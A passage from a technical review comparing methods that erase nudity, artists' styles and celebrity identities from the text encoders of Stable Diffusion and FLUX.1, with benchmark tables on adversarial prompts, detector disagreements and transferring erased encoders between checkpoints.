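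Aligning only the concept words does less harm to ordinary pictures, but doubling the preservation weight is a better way to reduce that harm because it gives a lower ASR and a slightly higher CLIP score.

TEA's losses exclude the padding tokens, whose vectors make up most of the text encoder output that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses for a short prompt. The low ASR suggests that training changes the padding vectors too, probably because they pass through the same retrained blocks and can attend to every word in the prompt.

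Many of the original anchors mention dresses, robes or swimwear, so TEA might have worked by learning to put clothes on people. To test this, the team built a second set of anchors by deleting the concept from the prompts without replacing it. For example, "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". The set also included light paraphrases. With these anchors, the average ASR rose only to 2.50%, so TEA doesn't depend on words for clothing.

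The team attributes the small rise to anchors that still hint at nudity, such as "a woman taking a bath". That explanation fits the bound, in which R_s is the chance that a safe prompt produces nudity. If some anchors produce nudity, making concept prompts resemble the anchors can't remove it completely.

During training, the current encoder processes the anchor prompts, so the vectors the discriminator receives for them change at every step. Farashah and colleagues also tried fixing these vectors at their original values, but training then failed for all three text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The discriminator's accuracy stayed high and the encoder's adversarial loss grew large. The researchers conclude that the discriminator became too strong too quickly to give the encoder a useful signal.

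A likely reason is that every update to the encoder slightly changes all of its outputs. If the anchor vectors come from the original encoder and the concept vectors from the retrained one, the discriminator can use those changes, rather than nudity, to tell the two sets apart. When both come from the same encoder, the changes affect both sets and are less useful for distinguishing them. Safe-CLIP and DES also have fixed targets, but they avoid this problem because they measure the distance to the target directly instead of using a discriminator.

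### How separable the prompts are at each layer

To see whether training had lowered the divergence, Farashah and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could still separate concept prompts from anchors. For each layer of the encoder, they averaged a prompt's token vectors into one vector, leaving out the padding. They then trained a linear classifier on half of the prompts, tested it on the other half, and converted its error rate ε into

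proxy distance = 2(1 − 2ε).

The distance is 0 for a classifier that is wrong half the time and 2 for one that is never wrong. The result is an average over ten random splits. Testing on new prompts is essential because a linear classifier on 768 numbers can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred training examples.

In the original encoder, concept prompts and safe prompts were easy to separate at every layer. TEA reduced the distance between them at every layer, and DES reduced it less. A control measurement compared concept prompts with unrelated COCO captions. That distance stayed close to 2 for all three encoders, which shows that TEA had not made all prompts alike.

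The control can't detect subtler damage. A distance close to 2 means only that a classifier can still tell the concept prompts from everyday captions, which it could do even if the encoder had begun to confuse prompts for two dogs with prompts for three. The spread ratio and neighbour overlap from the SAGE paper would be better checks because they compare harmless prompts with each other.

The main measurement also gives only a lower limit on the divergence, because a stronger classifier that reads the token vectors separately might find differences that a linear classifier misses in their average. Even the best classifier in H would have to be wrong 47.5% of the time for the bound to give the 6% in the earlier example.

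Farashah and colleagues write that the smaller reduction for DES is consistent with its weaker erasure. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, DES has an average ASR of 1.18%, practically the same as TEA's 1.14%. DES moves concept prompts to distant targets, where a classifier can easily recognize them, but the denoiser doesn't draw nudes from them. Lowering the divergence is therefore one way to erase a concept, but not the only one.

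### Three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large encodes each prompt with two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL. The model joins their token vectors into one sequence, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025). Its denoiser is a transformer in which text tokens and image patches attend to each other.

Retraining only one encoder would probably leave the others able to convey the concept. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, reports that the developers left out each encoder 46.3% of the time during training, so the model learned to work with any combination. When they removed T5 from the finished model, people found its pictures just as attractive and nearly as faithful to the prompt.

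Farashah and colleagues therefore retrained all three encoders for nudity, each with its own discriminator. They raised the weight of the adversarial loss to 1.0 and used higher learning rates than for version 1.4. They compared the result with DES and with SAFREE, which adjusts prompt embeddings during generation and needs no training. The averages also include P4D.

| Method | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | Average ASR |
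|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.30% | 37.97% | 42.79% |
| SAFREE | 23.10% | 26.58% | 25.10% |
| DES | 17.70% | 32.91% | 24.86% |
| TEA | 5.40% | 6.33% | 7.49% |

(The first version of the TEA paper gave averages of 43.46% for the unedited model and 7.42% for TEA. The difference comes from P4D.)

TEA clearly erases more than the other two methods, but it leaves more nudity in Stable Diffusion 3 than in version 1.4, even though the unedited model starts from a much lower rate. That rate is probably lower because the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 removed explicit images from the training data and because attackers designed many of the adversarial prompts for older models with a single CLIP encoder.

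TEA erases concepts more strongly than DES, but it also reduces prompt matching more. On 1,000 COCO captions, TEA lowered the CLIP score from 32.25 to 31.10, while DES left it almost unchanged at 32.21. DES may have changed these encoders too little. A run of DES with more weight on erasure would show whether TEA's advantage comes from its method or from a more aggressive setting.

TEA takes about five seconds to train for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and, like DES and HiRM, never runs the denoiser during training. Farashah and colleagues call it the fastest of the training-based methods they compared, but they did not include HiRM, which is faster. Training must take considerably longer for Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose T5-XXL encoder has 4.7 billion parameters, about 38 times as many as the single encoder in version 1.4.

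## How well these encoders erase nudity, styles and identities under the same tests

Most results so far come from the teams that designed the methods, and their test settings differ. The 2026 papers on TEA and SAGE each tested several erased encoders on the same nudity prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Neither included HiRM or few-shot unlearning, so the first table below omits those methods.

### Nudity

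Farashah et al. and Yousaf et al. both used the MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D collections of adversarial prompts. Each cell gives the ASR in percent, first from the TEA paper and then from the SAGE paper. A dash means that the team didn't report a result for that method.

| Method | Part edited | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.4 | none | 93.2 / 80.4 | 98.1 / 98.1 | 86.4 / 82.4 | 92.6 / 87.0 |
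| Safe-CLIP | encoder | 52.1 / 25.2 | 65.4 / 65.4 | 50.4 / 57.7 | 56.0 / 49.4 |
| SafeR-CLIP | encoder | – / 24.6 | – / 73.8 | – / 43.0 | – / 47.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | encoder | 2.1 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.4 / 0.1 |
| DES | encoder | 1.5 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 2.8 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 1.0 |
| SAGE | encoder | – / 0.4 | – / 2.8 | – / 1.0 | – / 1.4 |
| TEA | encoder | 1.2 / – | 0.0 / – | 2.2 / – | 1.1 / – |
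| ESD | denoiser | 45.6 / – | 26.2 / – | 26.1 / – | 32.6 / – |
| GLoCE | denoiser | 3.8 / – | 0.0 / – | 5.5 / – | 3.1 / – |
| STEREO | denoiser | – / 2.2 | – / 2.8 | – / 3.3 | – / 2.8 |

AdvUnlearn, DES, SAGE and TEA all end up at about 1% or less, too close to rank. On the 1,379 prompts from MMA (1,000), Ring-A-Bell (107) and P4D (272, inferred from the percentages), TEA produced 18 nude pictures, DES 19 and AdvUnlearn 25. AdvUnlearn did best in Yousaf and colleagues' test.

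GLoCE and STEREO, which edit the denoiser, come close to these results, both reaching about 3%. Farashah and colleagues found a clearer advantage for encoder methods under white-box attacks, where TEA had the lowest ASR in all three tests. One exception is AEGIS, which edits the denoiser and withstood UnlearnDiffAtk better than AdvUnlearn did.

The published averages for Safe-CLIP, 56.0% in the TEA paper and 38.1% in the SAGE paper, are further apart than the table suggests. Most of this gap comes from the choice of prompts. The SAGE average also includes SneakyPrompt, a set of 124 adversarial prompts, and the sexual prompts from I2P. These are easier to block, since the unedited model produced nudity for only 42.7% of the SneakyPrompt prompts and 34.3% of the I2P ones. On the three prompt collections that both papers use, Safe-CLIP's averages are within seven points of each other.

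The remaining difference is harder to explain. Farashah and colleagues used a lower NudeNet threshold for MMA than for the other collections, so Yousaf and colleagues could have found lower rates on MMA because they used a higher threshold. That wouldn't explain the P4D results, where Yousaf and colleagues found less nudity from the unedited model but more from Safe-CLIP. The two teams probably tested different versions of Safe-CLIP, as their image-quality scores also suggest. With either version, about half of the adversarial prompts still produced nudity.

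The two papers may also share some of their data. An appendix to the SAGE paper gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and for nine methods the rates on Ring-A-Bell and P4D match the TEA paper's rates for version 1.4 to the last digit. Two different denoisers are unlikely to produce the same counts that often, so both tables probably draw on the same earlier runs. On MMA, four of the nine rates match and the other five are higher in the TEA paper, as expected if the TEA team reran only those five with the lower threshold. AdvUnlearn and GLoCE are among the four that match, so their MMA rates may be too low. However, the SAGE paper's main results for version 1.4 are different numbers, and they also put AdvUnlearn and DES at 1% or below.

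### What the detectors count as nudity

The detector's threshold explains only part of the variation between papers. *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts* (2024) reports nudity in 16.7% of the original Stable Diffusion's pictures for I2P prompts, with a threshold of 0.3. Lee and colleagues reported 17.8% with a threshold of 0.45, although a higher threshold should flag fewer pictures. Other choices, such as which body parts count as nudity, must also matter.

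Yousaf and colleagues' count of body parts on I2P shows how much that choice can matter. NudeNet found 613 exposed parts in the unedited model's pictures, but 127 of these were bellies and 152 were armpits, which people in ordinary summer clothes often show. After DES, 13 detections remained, and ten of them were bellies or armpits. Much of what a strong method seems to leave behind may therefore not be nudity. The same explanation doesn't account for Safe-CLIP's results, since 90 of the 137 exposed female breasts remained.

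Farashah and colleagues ran a similar count and found that TEA removed more than 99% of detections, leaving only eight. It removed male body parts about as thoroughly as female ones, even though nearly all of its training prompts describe women, so the encoder had apparently learned to suppress nudity in general.

Detectors can also miss a nude in a painting or a distorted picture, which makes a method look better than it is. Their mistakes differ from detector to detector and from model to model, so the ranking of methods may depend on which detector is used. Yousaf and colleagues used three classifiers to judge the same pictures, generated under a white-box attack called U3-Attack. The attack searches for token strings whose CLIP embeddings match that of an unsafe phrase, and a blocklist keeps it from using the unsafe words. The table gives the ASR according to each classifier.

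| Model | Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Q16 | Multi-headed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.4 | 84.5% | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.8% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| SAGE | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Of the detectors, the safety checker flags the fewest pictures from the unedited model but the most from AdvUnlearn, so no single correction to its threshold would reconcile the results. By its count, AdvUnlearn is five times as vulnerable as SAGE, but by Q16's count the two are nearly equal.

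The methods also ranked differently on Ring-A-Bell under Lee and colleagues' language-model judge than under NudeNet. TraSCE, which steers the denoising steps, fell from fifth to eighth, and MACE rose from sixth to fourth. Some of these changes may be unrelated to nudity, since the judge's instructions also covered violence, hate and illegal activities.

### Artists' styles

Farashah and colleagues erased the styles of Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan, a living artist, in separate runs. The table gives the LPIPS distance for prompts naming the erased artist ("erased") and other artists ("others"), and the difference between the two ("gap").

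| Method | McKernan: erased | others | gap | Van Gogh: erased | others | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| DES | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| GLoCE (denoiser) | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| UCE (denoiser) | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| ESD (denoiser) | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

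TEA has the largest gap for Van Gogh, just ahead of UCE, but GLoCE, UCE and DES all do better than TEA for McKernan. The encoder methods also change pictures in other artists' styles much more than UCE and GLoCE do. With TEA, these pictures changed about half as much as pictures in the erased style.

The results are similar in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the team compared TEA only with DES and SAFREE. TEA's gaps were 0.20 for Van Gogh and 0.09 for McKernan. DES had gaps of 0.05 and 0.01, so it changed other artists' pictures nearly as much as those of the artist it was supposed to erase.

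However, LPIPS compares two pictures location by location rather than measuring their style, so moving a cypress from the left side to the right raises the distance even if every brushstroke still looks like Van Gogh's. A picture that lost the swirling strokes but kept its composition could have only a moderate distance. Two methods can also have the same gap even if one changes everything a lot and the other changes little.

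A classifier that recognizes artists gives more direct evidence. Amara and colleagues also ran their CLIP test on the 15 erased artists. CLIP recognized the artist in 72.3% of the original model's pictures, compared with 14.5% for AdvUnlearn, 15.1% for ESD and 21.1% for UCE. By this measure, UCE is only slightly weaker than ESD, although its LPIPS distances for erased artists are much smaller. The LPIPS and CLIP tests used different artists, but the comparison suggests that a style can disappear without a very large change to the picture.

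CLIP is also an imperfect measure of style, since it may identify Van Gogh by sunflowers and starry skies as well as by brushwork. The UnlearnCanvas classifier is probably more reliable because it was trained specifically on the benchmark's styles, and HiRM and Diff-QuickFix both did well on it. The TEA paper doesn't use UnlearnCanvas, so we can't say whether TEA or HiRM removes styles better.

### Celebrities

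There is much less evidence on identities. The papers that introduced few-shot unlearning, HiRM and SAGE didn't test whether those methods can erase a person, and Safe-CLIP targets categories of unsafe content. Farashah and colleagues did compare how well TEA, AdvUnlearn and DES erase identities, using a benchmark from the MACE paper.

They erased one celebrity (Melania Trump), then five actors and models, then ten. For each setting, they generated 250 pictures of the erased people and 2,500 pictures of 100 others, and used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to identify the person in each picture. TEA's training data contained ten prompts for each erased celebrity, with five anchors per prompt. Each erased celebrity had a separate discriminator, trained only on that person's prompts.

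After TEA erased celebrities, the detector recognized them less than 1% of the time in all three settings. It recognized the other 100 celebrities 89.7% of the time after one erasure, close to the original model's 89.8%, but only 82.6% after ten. AdvUnlearn and DES preserved fewer of the other identities than TEA in every setting.

To combine the two results, the benchmark uses a harmonic mean. If a is the recognition rate for erased celebrities and s is the rate for the others, the score is

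H = 2(1 − a)s / (1 − a + s).

With ten celebrities erased, TEA's rates give an H of just over 90%. GLoCE scored slightly higher with both five and ten erased because it hardly affected the other celebrities, although the detector still recognized 5.2% of the erased ones. GLoCE adds a separate module to the denoiser for each celebrity and activates it only when needed, whereas TEA changes weights that every prompt uses.

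A model can have a low recognition rate without having lost the person's identity, because the benchmark counts a picture with no face as a successful erasure. Farashah and colleagues therefore measured how many pictures of the erased celebrities contained a detectable face. They also ran two white-box attacks on the models with ten erased celebrities.

| Method | Pictures with a face | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, Ring-A-Bell |
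|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 70.8% (one erased), 82.8% (five) | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| DES | 75.2% (ten) | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| TEA | at least 96.8% in every setting | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| ESD (denoiser) | 66.0% to 73.6% | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| UCE (denoiser) | above 98% in every setting | 76.0% | 8.4% |
| GLoCE (denoiser) | above 98% in every setting | 38.0% | 14.0% |

Missing faces can account for only part of a low recognition score. If a method left every identity intact but drew no face in 30% of pictures, recognition would fall from about 90% to 63%, still far above the rates of a successful method. Drawing a different person, as TEA usually does, is still better than drawing no one, because a user who asks for a portrait still gets one.

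The encoder methods withstand the white-box attacks much better than the denoiser methods, but their scores are too close to rank them against each other. UnlearnDiffAtk used only 50 pictures, so the difference between TEA's 4% and the 6% for AdvUnlearn and DES is one picture.

The detector reports only its best guess, so these tests don't show whether a person would still see a resemblance. The averages over 100 other celebrities could also hide larger losses for a few. The ten erased names include Anna Faris, Anna Kendrick and Amy Adams, so the model may lose more of its ability to depict other people called Anna or Amy than people with unrelated names. Farashah and colleagues don't break the results down by name.

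In video generation, erasing one person through changes on the text side can also make others harder to recognize. *EraseSAE* (2026) compares methods for erasing one of five celebrities from HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, and checks whether the other four remain recognizable. VideoEraser, which manipulates text embeddings, reduced recognition of Donald Trump to 3.0% but preserved the others only 52.1% of the time. This is weak evidence that TEA would do the same, because VideoEraser doesn't retrain the encoder.

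### Reliability and the cost to related concepts

Nudity is the concept these encoders erase most reliably when the attacker uses ready-made prompts, and several methods scored about 1% in two teams' tests. But against the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk, AdvUnlearn held up much better for Van Gogh's style than for nudity, and all three encoder methods did well for celebrities, probably because a name has few substitutes. The results for identities are the most promising, but they come from one team and few attacked pictures.

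Erasing styles probably does the most damage to related concepts. In Amara and colleagues' tests, AdvUnlearn reduced recognition of similar artists by about 42 percentage points. Erasing objects, such as cats, reduced recognition of similar ones, such as tigers, by about 21 points, from 85.0% to 64.3%. The damage to artists may be larger because an artist's name is often the only indication the model has of which style to use, whereas tigers and cats also differ in many visible ways.

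Erasing nudity can damage the model's ability to draw people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found that AdvUnlearn often failed to draw anyone for the prompt "A person" after it had erased nudity. It also lost the ability to draw stars when it erased Van Gogh, and fresh water when it erased the tench. The nudity results may therefore look better than they are, since a model that often fails to draw people will also draw fewer naked people. The celebrity test includes a face check to catch this problem, but the ASR for nudity has no equivalent.

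Kim and colleagues propose a measure called the CARE score. For "person", they generate pictures from harmless prompts containing the word, then have CLIP compare each picture with "person" and 80 names of everyday objects. The score is the share of pictures for which "person" is the best match. It correlated well (0.905) with human judgements of whether the concept was present. The main disagreement was over STEREO, whose pictures still contained people, but so distorted that CLIP often failed to recognize them.

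They also suggest a better retain set, built from the words that CLIP associates with pictures of the erased concept. A filter removes words that are too close to the concept, such as "naked", and words unrelated to it.

The harm can also reach identities that nobody tried to erase. Lee and colleagues combined a denoiser from which SPEED had erased 50 celebrities with a HiRM encoder trained only to erase nudity. Recognition of the other celebrities fell from 88.5% to 79.3%, while the CLIP score on COCO captions was 0.304, close to the 0.306 with HiRM alone. The nudity edit thus reduced recognition more than TEA did by erasing ten celebrities, and the loss barely showed in the usual quality measure.

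## Using an erased encoder in other checkpoints

Plug-in transfer means loading an erased encoder into another model without further training. Kim and Qi list it as a strength of editing CLIP and write that it works as long as the other model's denoiser still depends on CLIP. That condition is too broad, because CLIP comes in several sizes and a denoiser works only with the one it was trained with.

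### Which models share an encoder

| Model | Text encoders | What the denoiser receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and their community fine-tunes | CLIP ViT-L/14 | token vectors |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | token vectors |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | token vectors from both, pooled vector from the larger |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP ViT-L/14, CLIP ViT-bigG/14 and T5-XXL | token vectors from all three, pooled vectors from both CLIPs |
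| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL | pooled vector from CLIP, token vectors from T5 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | token vectors |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3 | token vectors |

An encoder erased for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fits any other 1.x model but not version 2.x, whose token vectors have 1,024 numbers instead of 768. In SDXL it could replace one of the two encoders, but the other would still convey the concept. SDXL also takes its token vectors from each encoder's second-to-last block, so a loss on the encoder's final output controls them only indirectly.

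The last two rows come from *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026). The newer open models in these rows encode prompts with a language model or a vision-language model, so an erased CLIP or T5 encoder is of no use in them.

### What a transfer requires

Both models need the same encoder architecture for the weights to fit. They also need the same tokenizer, because the encoder looks up each token's vector by the token's number.

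A perfect fit still doesn't guarantee erasure. Let G₂ be the second model's denoiser and everything after it, and let h₂(z) be the chance that G₂ draws the concept from the embedding z. With the erased encoder τ′, the second model becomes

M₂(p) = G₂(τ′(p)).

Training made τ′ map concept prompts to embeddings from which the first model rarely generates the concept. The transfer works if h₂ is also low at those embeddings. That is likely if G₂ learned from embeddings close to the original encoder's and later fine-tuning hasn't changed its response to them.

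The bound behind TEA, R_c ≤ R_s + ½d, may allow more of the erased concept in another checkpoint. For a fixed set of classifiers, the divergence d depends only on the encoder, so a transfer doesn't change it. But R_s, the rate at which safe prompts produce the concept, depends on the denoiser. Suppose a checkpoint has been fine-tuned on erotic pictures until "a woman by a window" produces nudity 30% of the time. Even if the encoder made "a nude woman by a window" indistinguishable from that prompt, 30% of the pictures would still contain nudity.

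The destination of the concept prompts probably matters too. Every denoiser that learned from an encoder has handled its embeddings of ordinary harmless captions, so these should be fairly safe destinations in any of the models. Some methods choose less familiar ones. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, for example, minimize

mean distance(τ′(s), τ(s)) − λ · mean distance(τ′(u), τ(u)),

where s is a safe prompt, u an unsafe one and λ a weight. The second term pushes unsafe prompts away from their old embeddings without saying where they should go. Two denoisers could respond quite differently to the place where they end up.

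### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its fine-tunes

Zhang and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to erase nudity from the text encoder of version 1.4, then loaded that encoder into version 1.5 and two popular community checkpoints from the same family, DreamShaper and Protogen. The ASR is again for UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Model | ASR, own encoder | ASR, erased encoder | FID, own → erased | CLIP score, own → erased |
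|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.4 (trained here) | 100% | 21.13% | 16.70 → 19.34 | 0.311 → 0.290 |
| v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 → 19.27 | 0.311 → 0.289 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 → 24.47 | 0.314 → 0.298 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 → 27.40 | 0.312 → 0.295 |

The erasure worked at least as well in version 1.5 as in version 1.4. If the test used the usual 142 prompts, the attack succeeded on 23 of them in version 1.5 and on 30 in version 1.4. Version 1.5 is the easiest case for transfer because the two versions share an ancestor and the same frozen encoder. With the erased encoder, the attack success rate was still about half its original value in Protogen and about two-thirds in DreamShaper.

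The obvious explanation is that people who make community checkpoints fine-tune the denoiser on pictures they like, often of people, and this can change what it draws from a given embedding. If a checkpoint tends to draw bare skin, a weaker hint in the prompt is enough to produce it.

The checkpoints may also have come with altered text encoders. Stable Diffusion checkpoints normally include an encoder, some fine-tuning methods train it along with the denoiser, and people who merge two checkpoints often average their encoders too. Zhang and colleagues describe each model's original encoder only as the one associated with it, so it is unclear whether DreamShaper's or Protogen's differs from version 1.4's. If it does, the swap removed the checkpoint's own encoder changes along with nudity.

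The CLIP scores suggest that any such difference is small. A denoiser that relied on a very different encoder should follow prompts much worse after the swap, yet the score fell by 0.017 in DreamShaper and 0.016 in Protogen, less than the 0.022 in version 1.5. FID rose more in the two community models, but it also started higher, and the relative increase was 14% to 19% in all four models. Loading the unedited version 1.4 encoder into DreamShaper would have tested this directly, because any change in the pictures could come only from a difference between the two original encoders.

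AdvUnlearn may be part of the problem because it trains the encoder through version 1.4's denoiser, so its embeddings may suit that denoiser better than others. DES, HiRM and TEA train without the denoiser, so their training can't fit the embeddings to it in this way. It isn't yet known whether that helps in DreamShaper.

Lee and colleagues tested a more mildly fine-tuned checkpoint, a version 1.5 model with a low-rank adapter that makes its pictures more attractive. They replaced its text encoder with one from which HiRM had erased dogs or frogs, and used prompts of the form "An image of beautiful ...". In the published samples, the dog disappears but the park behind it stays, and cats and lakes look as they did before. Diff-QuickFix's encoder also transferred well.

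Two methods that edit the denoiser did worse in the same test. UCE changed the cat's pose, and MACE removed the cat along with the dog. These edits and an adapter in the denoiser both change the same network, so they can interfere with each other, whereas an erased encoder does not change the adapter's weights. But the evidence is a few pictures, with no measured rates.

Denoiser edits can transfer too. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), which introduced SPM, trained a small adapter to erase nudity from version 1.4's denoiser. Moved without further training to ChillOutMix, a checkpoint tuned towards such content, the adapter suppressed exposed body parts in the sample pictures. But it needs a denoiser with the same layers, whereas an encoder can move to a completely different kind of denoiser, as the tests on FLUX.1 show.

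### Replacing only CLIP in FLUX.1

FLUX.1-dev uses the same CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder as version 1.4, but its transformer denoiser receives only CLIP's pooled vector, which it combines with the noise level to scale and shift its features. The token vectors all come from T5. Erasing a concept from the CLIP encoder therefore changes only that one vector, and the unedited T5 still supplies a full description of the nude.

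Lee and colleagues loaded HiRM's and Diff-QuickFix's CLIP encoders into FLUX.1-dev and compared them with methods that edit its denoiser. EraseAnything was designed for this architecture. The two Ring-A-Bell columns are for the shortest and longest prompts. All columns give the ASR in percent except the last, which gives CLIP scores for 1,000 harmless captions.

| Edit | Ring-A-Bell, short | Ring-A-Bell, long | MMA | I2P | CLIP score |
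|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.42 | 87.37 | 25.40 | 4.49 | 0.308 |
| HiRM-R (CLIP) | 37.89 | 44.21 | 9.70 | 3.23 | 0.308 |
| Diff-QuickFix (CLIP) | 57.89 | 64.21 | 12.20 | 4.44 | 0.306 |
| UCE | 65.26 | 62.11 | 9.30 | 3.27 | 0.309 |
| ESD | 41.05 | 32.63 | 7.10 | 2.93 | 0.307 |
| EraseAnything | 29.47 | 26.32 | 6.60 | 2.64 | 0.305 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 11.58 | 6.32 | 3.20 | 1.83 | 0.302 |

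HiRM's encoder cuts the Ring-A-Bell rates by about half, which is a lot for a single vector, but the same method left at most 2.11% in version 1.4. On the real users' prompts in I2P, therate drops by only 28%, compared with 95% in version 1.4. Attackers optimized many of the adversarial prompts against a CLIP encoder, so these prompts may convey nudity more strongly through CLIP than through T5, whereas an ordinary sentence reaches the denoiser through both.

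An encoder with little influence on the picture can't damage it much, so the unchanged CLIP score is weak evidence that the erasure is harmless. In version 1.4, HiRM-R lowered the score from 0.315 to 0.304.

Poppi and colleagues ran the opposite test, and their results support the view that T5 matters more. They left FLUX.1-dev's CLIP encoder unchanged and shifted only the T5 vectors in a direction associated with safety. With one version of the method, the share of I2P prompts that produced unsafe images fell from 28.6% to 12.4%, a relative drop of 57%. They counted all kinds of unsafe content, so their result is only loosely comparable with HiRM's.

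On Ring-A-Bell, Diff-QuickFix did nearly as well as HiRM in version 1.4, with rates between 4% and 6%, but its rates in FLUX.1-dev are between 52% and 64%. Lee and colleagues conclude that strong transfer is an advantage of HiRM rather than a property of every edit to CLIP. The pooled vector may explain the difference. CLIP computes it at the end marker, and HiRM's loss acts on every position, including that one. Diff-QuickFix computes its edit at the last token of each term on its list. The denoiser in version 1.4 receives that token's vector directly, but in FLUX.1-dev the edit has an effect only if it carries through eleven more blocks to the end marker. This would also explain why Diff-QuickFix transferred well in the adapter test, where the denoiser used token vectors.

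Most of the methods trained on FLUX.1-dev itself erase more than the transferred encoder does. Combining the two approaches works better than either alone:

| Denoiser edit combined with HiRM-R's encoder | Ring-A-Bell, short | Ring-A-Bell, long | MMA | I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.63 | 4.21 | 3.30 | 2.51 | 0.306 |
| EraseAnything | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.305 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 3.16 | 2.11 | 4.40 | 1.11 | 0.302 |

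HiRM's encoder alone leaves 43% of the original successes on the short Ring-A-Bell prompts. If the two edits acted independently, adding it should lower ESD's rate from 41.05% to about 18% and EraseAnything's from 29.47% to about 13%. The measured rates are lower still, at 12.63% and 3.16%. Perhaps the denoiser edits weaken the response to nudity so much that it depends on both encoders. Adding HiRM raised the ASR only for MMA with Kumari and colleagues' method, from 3.20% to 4.40%, or 12 more pictures in a thousand.

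### Replacing T5 as well

FLUX.1-dev uses two of the three text encoders that TEA retrained for Stable Diffusion 3.5, CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL. Farashah and colleagues loaded the retrained versions into FLUX.1-dev and left its denoiser unchanged. These two encoders supply all the information that FLUX.1-dev receives from the prompt. The table shows the ASR, measured with NudeNet.

| Encoders in FLUX.1-dev | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
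|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.90% | 72.15% | 58.68% | 66.24% |
| DES | 13.00% | 65.82% | 16.53% | 31.78% |
| TEA | 12.20% | 48.10% | 13.22% | 24.51% |

TEA's average falls by almost two-thirds, but it was only 7.49% with the same encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from Ring-A-Bell, where the rate rose from 6.33% before the transfer to 48.10% after it. On P4D, it rose from 10.74% to 13.22%.

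TEA's lead over DES also shrinks, from 17 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 3.5 to seven here. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, with TEA failing on 38 and DES on 52. On the 1,000 MMA prompts, they differ by only eight pictures.

The published examples of these Ring-A-Bell prompts are fluent sentences about paintings and sunbathers that mention nudity outright, unlike the strings of odd tokens common in other collections. A generator could have learned from harmless art how to paint a nude, which might make such prompts harder to suppress. But that doesn't explain why the same encoders handled them so well in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The two denoisers must respond differently to the same vectors, or the detector must respond differently to their pictures.

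*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) presents CLEAR, a method originally made for video generators that intervenes in the text encoder's representations. In FLUX.1-dev, it reduced the rate of nudity from 74.0% to 18.0%. This result is roughly comparable to TEA's, and both methods leave a sizeable amount of nudity, but CLEAR doesn't involve plugging an erased encoder into another checkpoint.

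### Detector errors on FLUX.1 pictures

Because the Ring-A-Bell rate was high, Farashah and colleagues looked at the pictures that NudeNet had flagged. In the examples they show, the people are clothed, and the detector responded to shoulders, midriffs and upper chests. FLUX.1-dev produces larger pictures with more realistic skin than version 1.4 does, and the team thinks this may set off the detector more easily.

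They therefore ran the safety classifier LlavaGuard on the same pictures and counted only those it rated unsafe because of nudity or sexual content.

| Prompts | Original encoders: NudeNet | LlavaGuard | TEA: NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% | 11.50% | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 46.84% | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 20.66% | 13.22% | 0.83% |

NudeNet detected nudity in 176 of the pictures generated with TEA's encoders, while LlavaGuard detected it in 17, so many of NudeNet's detections are probably false alarms. But 13 of the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts still produced pictures that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe, so the erasure is incomplete by either detector's count.

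LlavaGuard also gives a lower starting rate than NudeNet. Averaged over the three sets, the LlavaGuard rate falls from 26.3% to 5.9%, a relative drop of 78%, compared with 63% for NudeNet. The transfer therefore looks somewhat better under LlavaGuard, but by less than the 0.30% on MMA might suggest. The team didn't regrade DES's images with LlavaGuard, so only the NudeNet results show TEA ahead of DES.

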